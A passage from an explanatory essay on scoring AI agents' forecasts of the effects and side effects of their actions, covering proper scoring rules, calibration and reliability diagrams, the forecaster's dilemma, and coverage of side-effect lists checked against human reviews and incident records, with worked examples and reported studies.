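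A safer repair is to clip the report to between 0.001 and 0.999 and then score it normally. Reporting zero then has no advantage over reporting 0.001, but reports of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million also get the same score. Even the unclipped log score needs a lot of data when disasters are rare. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, about 37% of batches of 1,000 actions will contain none, and in those batches a forecaster who always reports zero gets a perfect score.

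### Ranges and quantities

For a quantity such as a response time, a forecaster may give quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The *pinball loss* scores a quantile *r* at level α against an outcome *x*:

$$L_\alpha(r,x) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(x-r) & \text{if } x \ge r \\ (1-\alpha)(r-x) & \text{if } x < r \end{cases}$$

For a forecast of the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each millisecond the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each millisecond it is below. Each millisecond added to the forecast therefore lowers the penalty by 0.9 if the outcome is above it and raises the penalty by 0.1 if the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 10% chance of being above the forecast, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 90% quantile they believe.

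A forecast that response times will rise by 5 to 20 milliseconds, with 80% confidence, usually means a 10% quantile of 5 and a 90% quantile of 20. If the rise is 12 milliseconds, the two pinball losses are 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5. If the rise is 26 milliseconds, the losses are 2.1 and 5.4, for a total of 7.5. A forecast of 0 to 100 would have a total loss of 10 in both cases, so making the range that wide doesn't help.

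Among methods whose ranges contain the right share of outcomes, the one with the narrowest ranges is not always the best. Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of making 95% ranges on 100,000 simulated forecasts. All three methods' ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest average range scored worse than the correct one (10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better), because its ranges shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

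If the forecast is a whole probability distribution, the usual choice is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most *z*?", added up over every possible *z*. Suppose a change is equally likely to slow responses by 5 or 15 milliseconds. Whichever occurs, a forecast that gives each value a probability of one half has a CRPS of 2.5, and a forecast of exactly 10 has a CRPS of 5.

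For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, which rewards reporting the median. The median is often a sensible forecast for a response time, but for a yes-or-no outcome it is 0 or 1, so absolute error doesn't reward reporting an honest probability. The CRPS also gives credit for being close, which exact matching does not.

### Effects that fail together

The easiest way to score a list of effects is to score each one separately and take the average. The average is proper if each score is proper, but it doesn't account for whether effects tend to happen together.

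Suppose a company can copy its data only through data export and the nightly backup, and both read the renamed column. Each has a 0.2 chance of breaking, but they nearly always break together, so the chance that both break is 0.19. One forecaster knows this. Another assumes the two are independent, which implies a chance of only 0.04. Both forecasters report 0.2 for each service, so they get identical scores whatever happens if each service is scored separately, even though the second greatly underestimated the chance that the company would be left with no way to copy its data.

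Scoring the joint distribution shows the difference. Each forecaster gives a probability to each of the four combinations, and the log score uses the probability given to the one that occurred.

| Combination | True probability | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither breaks | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Only export breaks | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Only backup breaks | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Both break | 0.19 | 0.04 |

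The forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects a log loss of 0.59, and the one who assumes independence expects 1.00.

The number of possible combinations doubles with every effect, so five effects have 32 and twenty have more than a million. It is more practical to add entries only for the few especially damaging combinations, such as "export and backup both break", and score them like any other effect. The *energy score* extends the CRPS to several quantities at once, but Waghmare and Ziegel report that it is rather insensitive to correlations between them. The *variogram score* addresses this by comparing the differences between pairs of quantities, but it is not strictly proper, so some wrong forecasts can score as well as the right one.

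### Severity weights and the forecaster's dilemma

A broken billing run usually matters more than a broken search page, so the scorer can multiply each effect's score by a severity weight. The total stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on what happens, because each term's expected score is still lowest at the honest probability. But someone who chose the weights after seeing the outcomes could make the agent look good or bad. Giving billing ten times the weight improves the agent's mean Brier score for the rename from 0.20 to 0.13, while giving export ten times the weight instead worsens it to 0.59.

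Weights that depend on the outcome are worse, because they change what the forecaster should report. If an effect counts ten times as much when it happens as when it doesn't, the best report under the Brier score is

$$p = \frac{10q}{10q + (1-q)}$$

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1 should then report 0.53. A team that wants to distinguish a brief billing failure from a long one should make them separate entries, each with its own weight.

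The extreme version scores only the cases that ended in disaster and gives all others a weight of zero. A forecaster then gets the best score by always reporting a probability of 1. Likewise, if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe is a good strategy. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*, in a paper of that name. They mention the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, though the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

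This can be unfair to a skilled forecaster, as a small example shows. Out of 1,000 software changes, 50 are risky, and 10 of those cause an outage. The skilled forecaster gives each risky change a 0.2 probability of causing an outage and each of the others zero, which is exactly right. An alarmist gives every change 0.9.

| Mean Brier score | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 outages only | 0.64 | 0.01 |
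| All 1,000 changes | 0.008 | 0.80 |

This matters for software teams because they typically write detailed reviews of outages and nothing about changes that went well. Scoring predictions against only those reviews would favor forecasters who exaggerate risk.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best use of the available information, while an "extremist" used the same information but shifted every forecast upward by 2.5 standard deviations. The first forecaster had the better mean CRPS over all the outcomes (0.46 against 2.05), but the extremist had the better mean on the highest 5% of outcomes (0.79 against 0.96). The reversal disappeared when predictability was high.

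The bias also affects people who don't intend to cheat. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone had predicted it. Even well-calibrated forecasts will look too low on such days, because the shop has selected days when demand was unusually high.

A team can concentrate on extremes and keep its scoring proper by selecting cases by something it knew beforehand, such as every change to the payment database, and scoring all of them. For quantities, it can use a weighted CRPS that counts high thresholds more, while still including the cases where nothing extreme happened. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, this weighting restored the correct order, with scores of 0.018 for the good forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. However, weighting does not necessarily make the better forecaster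 easier to identify, since the ordinary log score worked at least as well as the weighted rules in several of their tests.

### Why F1 is not a proper score

Machine-learning researchers seldom use proper scores to evaluate yes-or-no predictions. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found the Brier score in fewer than 15% and log loss in fewer than 5%. Measures that require a definite yes or no were much more common.

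The *World Agent* benchmark scores predicted changes with F1, which takes a list rather than probabilities, so a forecaster has to decide which effects are likely enough to include. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the best cutoff is half of the highest F1 the forecaster can achieve, so the cutoff for one effect depends on how predictable the others are.

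Under F1, whether a forecaster should list an effect can depend on the other effects scored with it, even if its own probability stays the same. For example, if 100 possible effects each have a probability of 0.3 and another 100 each have a probability of 0.9, about 120 will happen. Listing only the likelier group gives an F1 of about 0.82, and listing everything gives 0.75, so the forecaster should leave out the 0.3 group. If the likelier group's probability is 0.5 instead, listing only that group gives about 0.56 and listing everything gives about 0.57, so the forecaster should include the 0.3 group.

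Lipton and colleagues also showed that a forecaster who can't tell the effects apart at all should list all of them to maximize F1, however rare they are. F1 is still reasonable for comparing lists when no probabilities are available, but it shouldn't be the target for a system meant to report how likely each effect is.

### Training language models on proper scores

Proper scores can also serve as training rewards. Xu et al. (2026) note in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewarding a model only for correct answers does not discourage overconfidence. In theory, any strictly proper score should lead the model toward the same honest probabilities.

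*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the choice of score matters in practice. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using only information from before each event, and tested them on another 965. The copies had the same data, settings and number of training steps, but different rewards. The rewards included the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score (another standard proper rule) and two rules from the *beta family*, which lets the designer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 0.5.

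| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | Ranking (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, forecasting the test set's base rate of 28.5% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.204.

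All five rewards improved the Brier score, and the gain from training was much larger than most of the differences between rewards. With a single training run for each reward, the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score had the best log loss. But when Turtel and colleagues repeated those two conditions with three random seeds, the models trained on the log score had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the average AUCs were identical.

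The models differed more consistently in the kinds of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide forecast error into systematic bias, random noise and failure to use relevant information. Across the three seeds, the Brier-trained models made better use of information, while the log-trained models had less bias and noise. Less noise matters more to someone who acts on a single forecast than to someone who averages several, because averaging removes some of the noise.

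Rules with the same optimum can produce different forecasters because training stops long before it reaches that optimum. For each question, the model generated eight answers, and training reinforced each one according to how far its reward was above or below the group's average. The rule determines how large those differences are. If the event happens and two of the answers are 0.02 and 0.10, the better answer scores higher by 0.15 under the Brier score and by 1.61 under the log score. For answers of 0.50 and 0.58, the differences are 0.07 and 0.15. The difference between the low answers is therefore about eleven times as large as the difference between the middle ones under the log score, but only twice as large under the Brier score. As a result, models trained with the two rules learn most from different mistakes. This may also explain the poor calibration of the Beta(8,8) model, since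 its reward hardly varies among low probabilities and most of the events didn't happen.

The experiment used one base model and one set of tuning choices, and some models wrote about seven times as much text per answer as others, so the reward may not be the only cause of the differences. We can also learn little from it about rare harms, because more than a quarter of the events happened, and Turtel and colleagues clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the penalty for giving a near-zero probability to something that then happens. A developer who wants a model to forecast side effects that happen once in a thousand actions would need to test the rewards again on effects that rare.

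## Whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies

Two forecasters can get the same Brier score for different reasons. One may know which changes are risky but overstate every probability. The other's probabilities may be right on average but hardly differ between risky and safe changes. It helps to measure these problems separately because only the first is easy to correct.

A forecaster has good *calibration* if about 20% of the effects to which it gives a probability of 0.2 happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. It has good *discrimination* if it gives higher probabilities to the effects that happen than to those that don't. The scorer can learn little about either from a single action, such as a rename, so it needs many forecasts.

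### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. The scorer sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Each bin becomes one point, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of the predicted effects that happened on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the effects happened more often than forecast, and a point below it means they happened less often.

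Suppose an agent has made 200 forecasts of side effects using only two probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |

The diagram has one point above the diagonal and one below it, so the agent's probabilities are too extreme in both directions.

These differences are probably too large to be chance. If 0.2 were the right probability, the number of effects in 100 independent forecasts would have a standard deviation of 4, so 30 effects is 2.5 standard deviations too many. The 60 effects in the other bin are about 2.2 standard deviations too few. With only ten forecasts in a bin, chance could easily produce three effects instead of two. Forecasts about the same action are often not independent, because one cause can break several services at once. A hundred forecasts from five renames may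 provide little more evidence than five forecasts would, so a good diagram shows the number of actions as well as the number of forecasts for each point.

### Splitting the Brier score

To split the average Brier score, take a bin in which every forecast is *p<sub>k</sub>* and a share *o<sub>k</sub>* of the effects happened. Its average Brier score is

$$o_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-o_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

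This is the algebra that proved the Brier score proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Now average over all the bins, giving each a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* equal to its share of the forecasts. If *ō* is the overall share of effects that happened, the last term averages to

$$\sum_k w_k\, o_k(1-o_k) = \bar o(1-\bar o) - \sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2$$

and the whole score is therefore

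$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

In the example, each stated probability is 0.1 away from the observed frequency, so miscalibration is 0.1², or 0.01. Overall, 90 of the 200 effects happened, a base rate of 0.45. The two observed frequencies are each 0.15 away from that, so discrimination is 0.0225. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475, and depends only on the cases. The total is

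$$0.01 - 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.235$$

Averaging the 200 individual scores gives the same number. The split is exact only when all the forecasts in a bin are identical. If a bin mixes forecasts of 0.11 and 0.19, the split leaves a small remainder.

Replacing every 0.2 with 0.3 and every 0.7 with 0.6 would remove the miscalibration and improve the score to 0.225. This correction, called recalibration, needs to be tested on later forecasts because it is certain to work on the data used to choose it. Recalibration would not improve discrimination, which would require the agent to learn something new about which services are at risk.

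A forecaster that always states the base rate has perfect calibration. In this example it would state 0.45 every time, 45% of the effects would happen, and the diagram would show a single point on the diagonal. These forecasts would not help a team decide which of two services to check first, since both would get the same number. The forecaster's discrimination is zero and its Brier score is 0.2475, worse than the miscalibrated agent's.

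A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gave 0.3 to every effect that happened and 0.1 to every effect that didn't. Its miscalibration and its Brier score would both be large, at 0.226, but anyone who noticed the pattern could reduce the score to zero by reading 0.3 as 1 and 0.1 as 0.

The discrimination term does not depend on which group gets the higher forecast. If the agent had swapped its labels, giving 0.7 to the safer group and 0.2 to the riskier one, discrimination would still be 0.0225, and the mistake would show up as a miscalibration of 0.16. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so the swap would lower it from 0.65 to 0.35. Recalibrating the original forecasts would leave the AUC at 0.65, because the ranking stays the same.

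### Calibration error and the choice of bins

Researchers often summarize a reliability diagram with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap across the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|p_k - o_k|$$

The calibration error depends on how the scorer groups forecasts into bins. When a bin contains different probabilities, *p<sub>k</sub>* is their average. With one bin for each of the agent's two probabilities, the error is 0.10. With all 200 forecasts in a single bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.45, so the error is 0. If the forecasts had all differed slightly (0.201, 0.202 and so on) and each had its own bin, every observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and the error would be about 0.42.

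Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, but they work poorly for side effects because most of the forecasts fall below 0.1. Suppose an agent gives 500 possible breakages a probability of 0.01 and another 500 a probability of 0.09, and 25 in each group happen. The bin from 0 to 0.1 contains all 1,000 forecasts, with an average forecast of 0.05 and an observed frequency of 0.05, so the calibration error is zero. Yet breakages in the first group happened five times as often as the agent forecast. Putting each group in its own bin would give an error of 0.04.

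Small bins can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 forecasts near 0.5, sorted into 20 bins of ten, should expect a calibration error of about 0.12 by chance. A scorer can find this baseline for any set of forecasts by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities many times and calculating the error each time. Only an error well above the simulated ones is evidence of miscalibration.

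Calibration errors from different tests are hard to compare because the questions and bins may differ. Turtel and colleagues tested all their models on the same questions, so the lower calibration error after training can be compared with the error before it. The same error on another test with different bins might not reflect the same skill. Calibration error is also a poor target for training, because a model can bring it to about zero by always stating the base rate.

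### Ranges that contain the outcome

For quantities, the equivalent check is *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If an agent gives 100 ranges for changes in response time, each with 80% confidence, about 80 should contain the actual change. This count has a standard deviation of 4 from chance alone.

The 20 misses should also split about evenly, with ten outcomes below their ranges and ten above. If all 20 outcomes were slower than forecast, the agent's intervals would still have the correct coverage, but the agent would tend to underestimate delays.

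A forecaster can reach a target interval coverage by stating wide ranges. It could state a range of 0 to 1,000 milliseconds for 80 of the changes and an impossible range for the other 20, and get exactly 80% coverage without using any information about the software. The pinball loss prevents this by penalizing wide ranges even when they contain the outcome. Interval coverage helps diagnose what is wrong with a set of ranges, but the pinball loss is better for ranking forecasters.

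### Errors that cancel out

Good calibration over all forecasts can hide opposite errors in different groups. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 100 direct effects and 100 side effects.

| Kind of effect | Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 100 | 40 |
| Side | 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
| All | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |

The combined forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the agent overestimates the probability of benefits and underestimates the probability of harms. Both errors make its proposals look better than they are. If each direct effect is worth $12,000 and each side effect costs $10,000, an action with one possible effect of each kind would gain $1,000 on average according to the stated probabilities, but lose $1,200 according to the observed frequencies.

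Accurate forecasts for familiar actions can similarly hide errors about unfamiliar ones. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 changes a 5% chance of causing an outage. Of the 900 routine changes, 45 cause one. Of the 100 changes to systems the agent has never edited, 20 do. The overall observed frequency is 6.5%, which looks like a minor error, but the frequency for the unfamiliar systems is 20%, four times the forecast. People presumably need the agent's help most with those changes.

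The remedy is to check calibration within groups and, where there is enough data, to correct each group separately. The groups must depend on something the scorer knew before the action, such as the kind of effect, the horizon, or whether the agent had edited the system before. Grouping cases by how badly they turned out would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Dividing forecasts into more groups leaves less data in each. Two kinds of effect, five kinds of action and four horizons make 40 groups, so 1,000 forecasts would leave 25 in each. For forecasts of 0.2, the observed frequency in a group that size has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Even if all 40 groups were calibrated, about two would look miscalibrated at the usual 5% significance level. It seems best to start with the few divisions that could change a decision, such as direct versus side effects and familiar versus unfamiliar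 systems.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Running an experiment is an action with an uncertain result, so scientists can test whether models predict it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts wrote the questions from papers that appeared after March 2025, and the models had no web search. With each answer, a model rated its confidence, the question's difficulty, and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment, on scales from 1 to 5. A separate group of experts answered questions in their own fields and gave the same ratings.

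The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and the human experts about 20%. The experts' feasibility ratings matched their accuracy much better than the models' did. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible, while the models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Given the experts' overall accuracy of 20%, the questions they rated most feasible can have made up at most about a fifth of the total, even if they got only 5% of the others right.

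Sehwag and colleagues call this a failure of calibration, but the test mainly measures discrimination, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability and has no frequency to match. The models still seem overconfident on any ordinary reading of the scale. Without extra background information, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, at 25%, and its average confidence was 4.4. The human experts' average confidence was 3.0.

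The difficulty of the questions does not seem to explain why the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro got 36% of the multiple-choice questions right, and guessing gets roughly a quarter to a third right when there are three or four options. Many correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, which could not be identified from a confidence rating. But the experts did even worse on those questions, and their ratings were still informative across the benchmark. Their feasibility ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right. A laboratory using these models would therefore do better to ask an expert whether a result is predictable than to rely on the model's own confidence.

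The ratings partly tracked accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence averaged 3.8 on multiple-choice questions, where it got 34% right, and 2.2 on questions with numerical answers, where it got 14% right. But its confidence averaged 3.7 on free-form questions, where only 18% of its answers were fully correct. When Sehwag and colleagues supplied background facts selected by experts, the models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average, while their confidence stayed roughly the same.

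For the numerical questions, the experts set a range of acceptable answers and each model gave a single number, so *SciPredict* can't measure interval coverage. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Forecasting success before trying

An agent's forecast of whether it will complete a task is a forecast of a direct effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to give these forecasts as percentages, which are easier to check than ratings. In the first of three experiments, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that failing after a positive prediction would be a very costly mistake.

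Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast higher than the share of tasks it solved. Most models' forecasts still distinguished the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. This discrimination was generally no better in newer and larger models, although the Claude models showed a trend toward both better discrimination and less overconfidence.

This measure of overconfidence effectively puts all the forecasts into one bin. The agent with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.7 would get a perfect result, because its average forecast equals the base rate. A gap between the average forecast and the base rate still proves miscalibration. Dividing the forecasts into finer bins cannot make the calibration error smaller, so Barkan and colleagues' gaps are minimum estimates of how miscalibrated the models were.

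In the second experiment, each model was offered nine coding contracts in turn and saw the results of its earlier ones. It could accept or decline each contract, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Despite the feedback and the risk of losing money, every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

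Some models learned to act more cautiously. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 remained about as confident as before and roughly broke even. Models that increased their profits did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling the tasks apart. The models' choices were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, so inaccurate probabilities caused much of the loss.

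In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every step. Only four had significantly better discrimination after submitting their work than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others. An agent's updated forecast halfway through a change may therefore be no more reliable than its first one.

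Barkan and colleagues didn't ask the models about side effects. The models' overconfidence about success doesn't show whether they would overestimate or underestimate the probability of a side effect such as a broken backup.

### Why skill on news questions may not carry over

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled people on questions about current events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which luck could easily explain (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. A team of all 274 bots was still 12 points behind the professionals.

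In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion on another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

We can't infer from these results how well the same systems would forecast the side effects of an action. Some questions on news benchmarks come with a current market price, which is a strong hint. Dominus (2026) examined such questions in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench. Among forecasters with enough results to test, none reliably beat the price, and 442 did worse. Copying the price would have been a good strategy, but there is no market price to copy when forecasting whether, for example, renaming a column will break billing.

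News questions also tend to be about things with a public history, such as elections and company results, so a model can estimate a base rate. But the dependencies inside one company's software may not be written down anywhere. Side effects are usually rarer too, so good calibration on news questions is little evidence of good calibration on harms that follow one action in a thousand.

Forecasting tournaments also supply the questions. A bot in one would have been given "Will the nightly backup fail this week?", but the coding agent had to generate that question itself and failed to do so.

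## How many of the side effects the forecast caught

Side-effect coverage, also called recall, is the share of the side effects on a reference list that the forecast named. Unlike calibration and discrimination, it accounts for effects the forecaster never listed, such as the broken nightly backup. A stricter version counts an effect only if the forecast gave it at least some minimum probability.

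The score depends on where the reference list comes from. For the renamed column, the scorer could list the services that the reviewers named beforehand, the services that broke, or both.

| Reference list | Services on it | Agent named | Agent gave at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' list | billing, mobile app, backup | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| What broke | billing, export, backup | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
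| Both together | billing, export, mobile app, backup | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The first two rows match only by coincidence, since the agent gets credit for the mobile app in one and for data export in the other.

Both right-hand columns are worth reporting because effects missing from the list call for a wider search, while those listed with too low a probability call for better estimates.

To score coverage over many actions, the scorer must either pool all the side effects or average the actions' scores. If a forecaster catches the only side effect of one action and three of the nine side effects of another, pooling gives a coverage of 40% and averaging gives 67%. Pooling avoids having to invent a score for actions that had no side effects.

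### What agreement with a human list proves

A list of side effects written by human reviewers is convenient because they can write it before the action and include plausible effects that end up not occurring. Agreement with the list shows that the forecast includes the effects the reviewers thought of. The more effects the reviewers missed, the less this agreement shows about how many of the actual side effects the forecast caught.

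In 2009, teams at two English hospitals listed the mistakes staff could make when prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics. They used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists what can go wrong at each step of a process and scores how serious it is. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

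A language model that reproduced the teams' lists exactly would therefore score 100% against the lists and 59% against the incidents. If it also listed omitted doses, its coverage of the teams' lists would not rise, and the scorer would count the addition as an error.

The teams could have looked those incidents up, since nearly all of them happened before the teams met. Asking more people might also have helped. Shebl and colleagues invited 56 other staff to comment, and only three replied, but one of them pointed out further gaps, such as checking for allergies.

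People also predict effects that never occur. Molefe, in *Effective Impact Prediction*, followed up the environmental forecasts for two power stations and a pumped-storage scheme in South Africa. The forecasts covered 40 of the 44 impacts that occurred (91%). They also included seven impacts that did not occur, so 85% of the 47 predicted impacts occurred. Molefe suggests that practitioners list many impacts to reduce the risk of leaving one out.

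The 91% is probably too high. Molefe identified impacts from compliance audits and interviews with site staff, and based the interview questions on the predicted impacts. An unpredicted impact would therefore be recorded only if an auditor or interviewee brought it up. The four unpredicted impacts recorded were fly ash spills and three problems with water on the sites.

Scoring a forecaster against a list written only by experts can also penalize it for improving on that list. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied software that plans radiotherapy, for which experts had already listed hundreds of possible failures. Staff used four language models to suggest more. Of the 190 suggestions, 67 were duplicates and 44 were irrelevant or too vague to use. The experts judged the remaining 79, or 64% of the 123 distinct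 suggestions, to be new and worth keeping, and they put three of them above an earlier study's threshold for high risk. Scoring against the earlier lists would have counted all 79 as mistakes.

A failure judged worth keeping may never happen, and the clinical users who reviewed the riskiest new failures had not seen most of them in practice. Nair and colleagues also removed everything that the earlier analyses had found, so their results show what the models added to the experts' list but not how much of that list the models would have found.

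It seems best to score coverage against the record where there are enough actions, and against the human list for severe effects too rare to appear in the record. Someone should check the predicted effects that match neither before counting them as errors.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can verify before deployment that a list of hazards is complete. But comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and checks what share of a second catch is marked.

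Suppose one reviewer finds 20 possible side effects, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If that reviewer finds two-thirds of all effects, the 20 they found imply a total of 30:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of effects on both lists. Together the reviewers found 25 different effects, so about 5 remain unseen, but this estimate is rough. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 29.5 with a standard error of about 3.4, so the counts are consistent with anything from zero to about eleven unseen effects.

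The formula assumes that an effect found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is usually false because some effects are easier to see than others. Suppose there are really 40 effects, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 20 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 obscure ones. Each list then has about 20 entries, with about 16 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 24. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed at most one effect, when they had missed about 16. Effects that neither reviewer could find don't influence the estimate, so it is safer to read it as a minimum.

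Sharing lists causes a similar error. If the second reviewer in the original example copies four entries from the first reviewer's list, the second list grows to 19 and the overlap to 14. The estimate of unseen effects falls from 5 to about 2, although nobody has found anything new. This matters when engineers start from a language model's analysis. Siddique estimates, but has not measured, that they spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking the model's entries and the rest looking for others. If the engineers and the model work separately and combine their lists afterwards, the overlap gives a better estimate of how many effects both missed. But the model has learned from what people write about accidents, so it may well miss the same effects as the engineers.

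Other errors make the estimate too high. If reviewers divide the work, so that one examines databases and the other user interfaces, their lists will have little overlap. A scorer may also fail to notice that two entries describe the same effect. Missing two of the ten matches would raise the estimate of unseen effects from 5 to between 10 and 11.

A single rename is too small for this method. The agent listed four breakages and the reviewers three, with two in common, which gives an estimate of six possible breakages. If they had shared only one, the estimate would have been twelve.

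### When two entries describe the same effect

If the agent writes "billing breaks" and a reviewer writes "customers stop getting invoices", most people would count a match, but a program that compares the words might not. The program might also match "billing breaks if the rename runs before the update" with "billing breaks if the rename runs after the update", even though the two contradict each other.

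Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, show that predictions can closely resemble an expert's even when most of them are invalid. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines a chemical plant by asking what would happen if each flow, pressure or temperature were higher or lower than intended. Four language models wrote such studies from the same plant diagram. All four had F1 scores above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. This may be partly because HAZOP worksheets use a small set of standard phrases, so a wrong scenario can look much like a right one.

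Automatic matching also misses paraphrases. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the risks that developers describe in their models' documentation. A program removed near-duplicates by comparing wording and meaning, which left 3,588 risks. People then read these and cut another fifth.

Even a careful reader sometimes can't settle whether two entries match, because the answer depends on what counts as one effect. The highest-scoring new failure in the radiotherapy study was "QA step bypassed", meaning that staff skip a check because they think the software has already done it. An earlier expert list included "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues treated these as different failures because one is caused by confusion over who is responsible and the other by too much trust in the software's output. A scorer who matched entries by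 what goes wrong would have counted them as the same failure.

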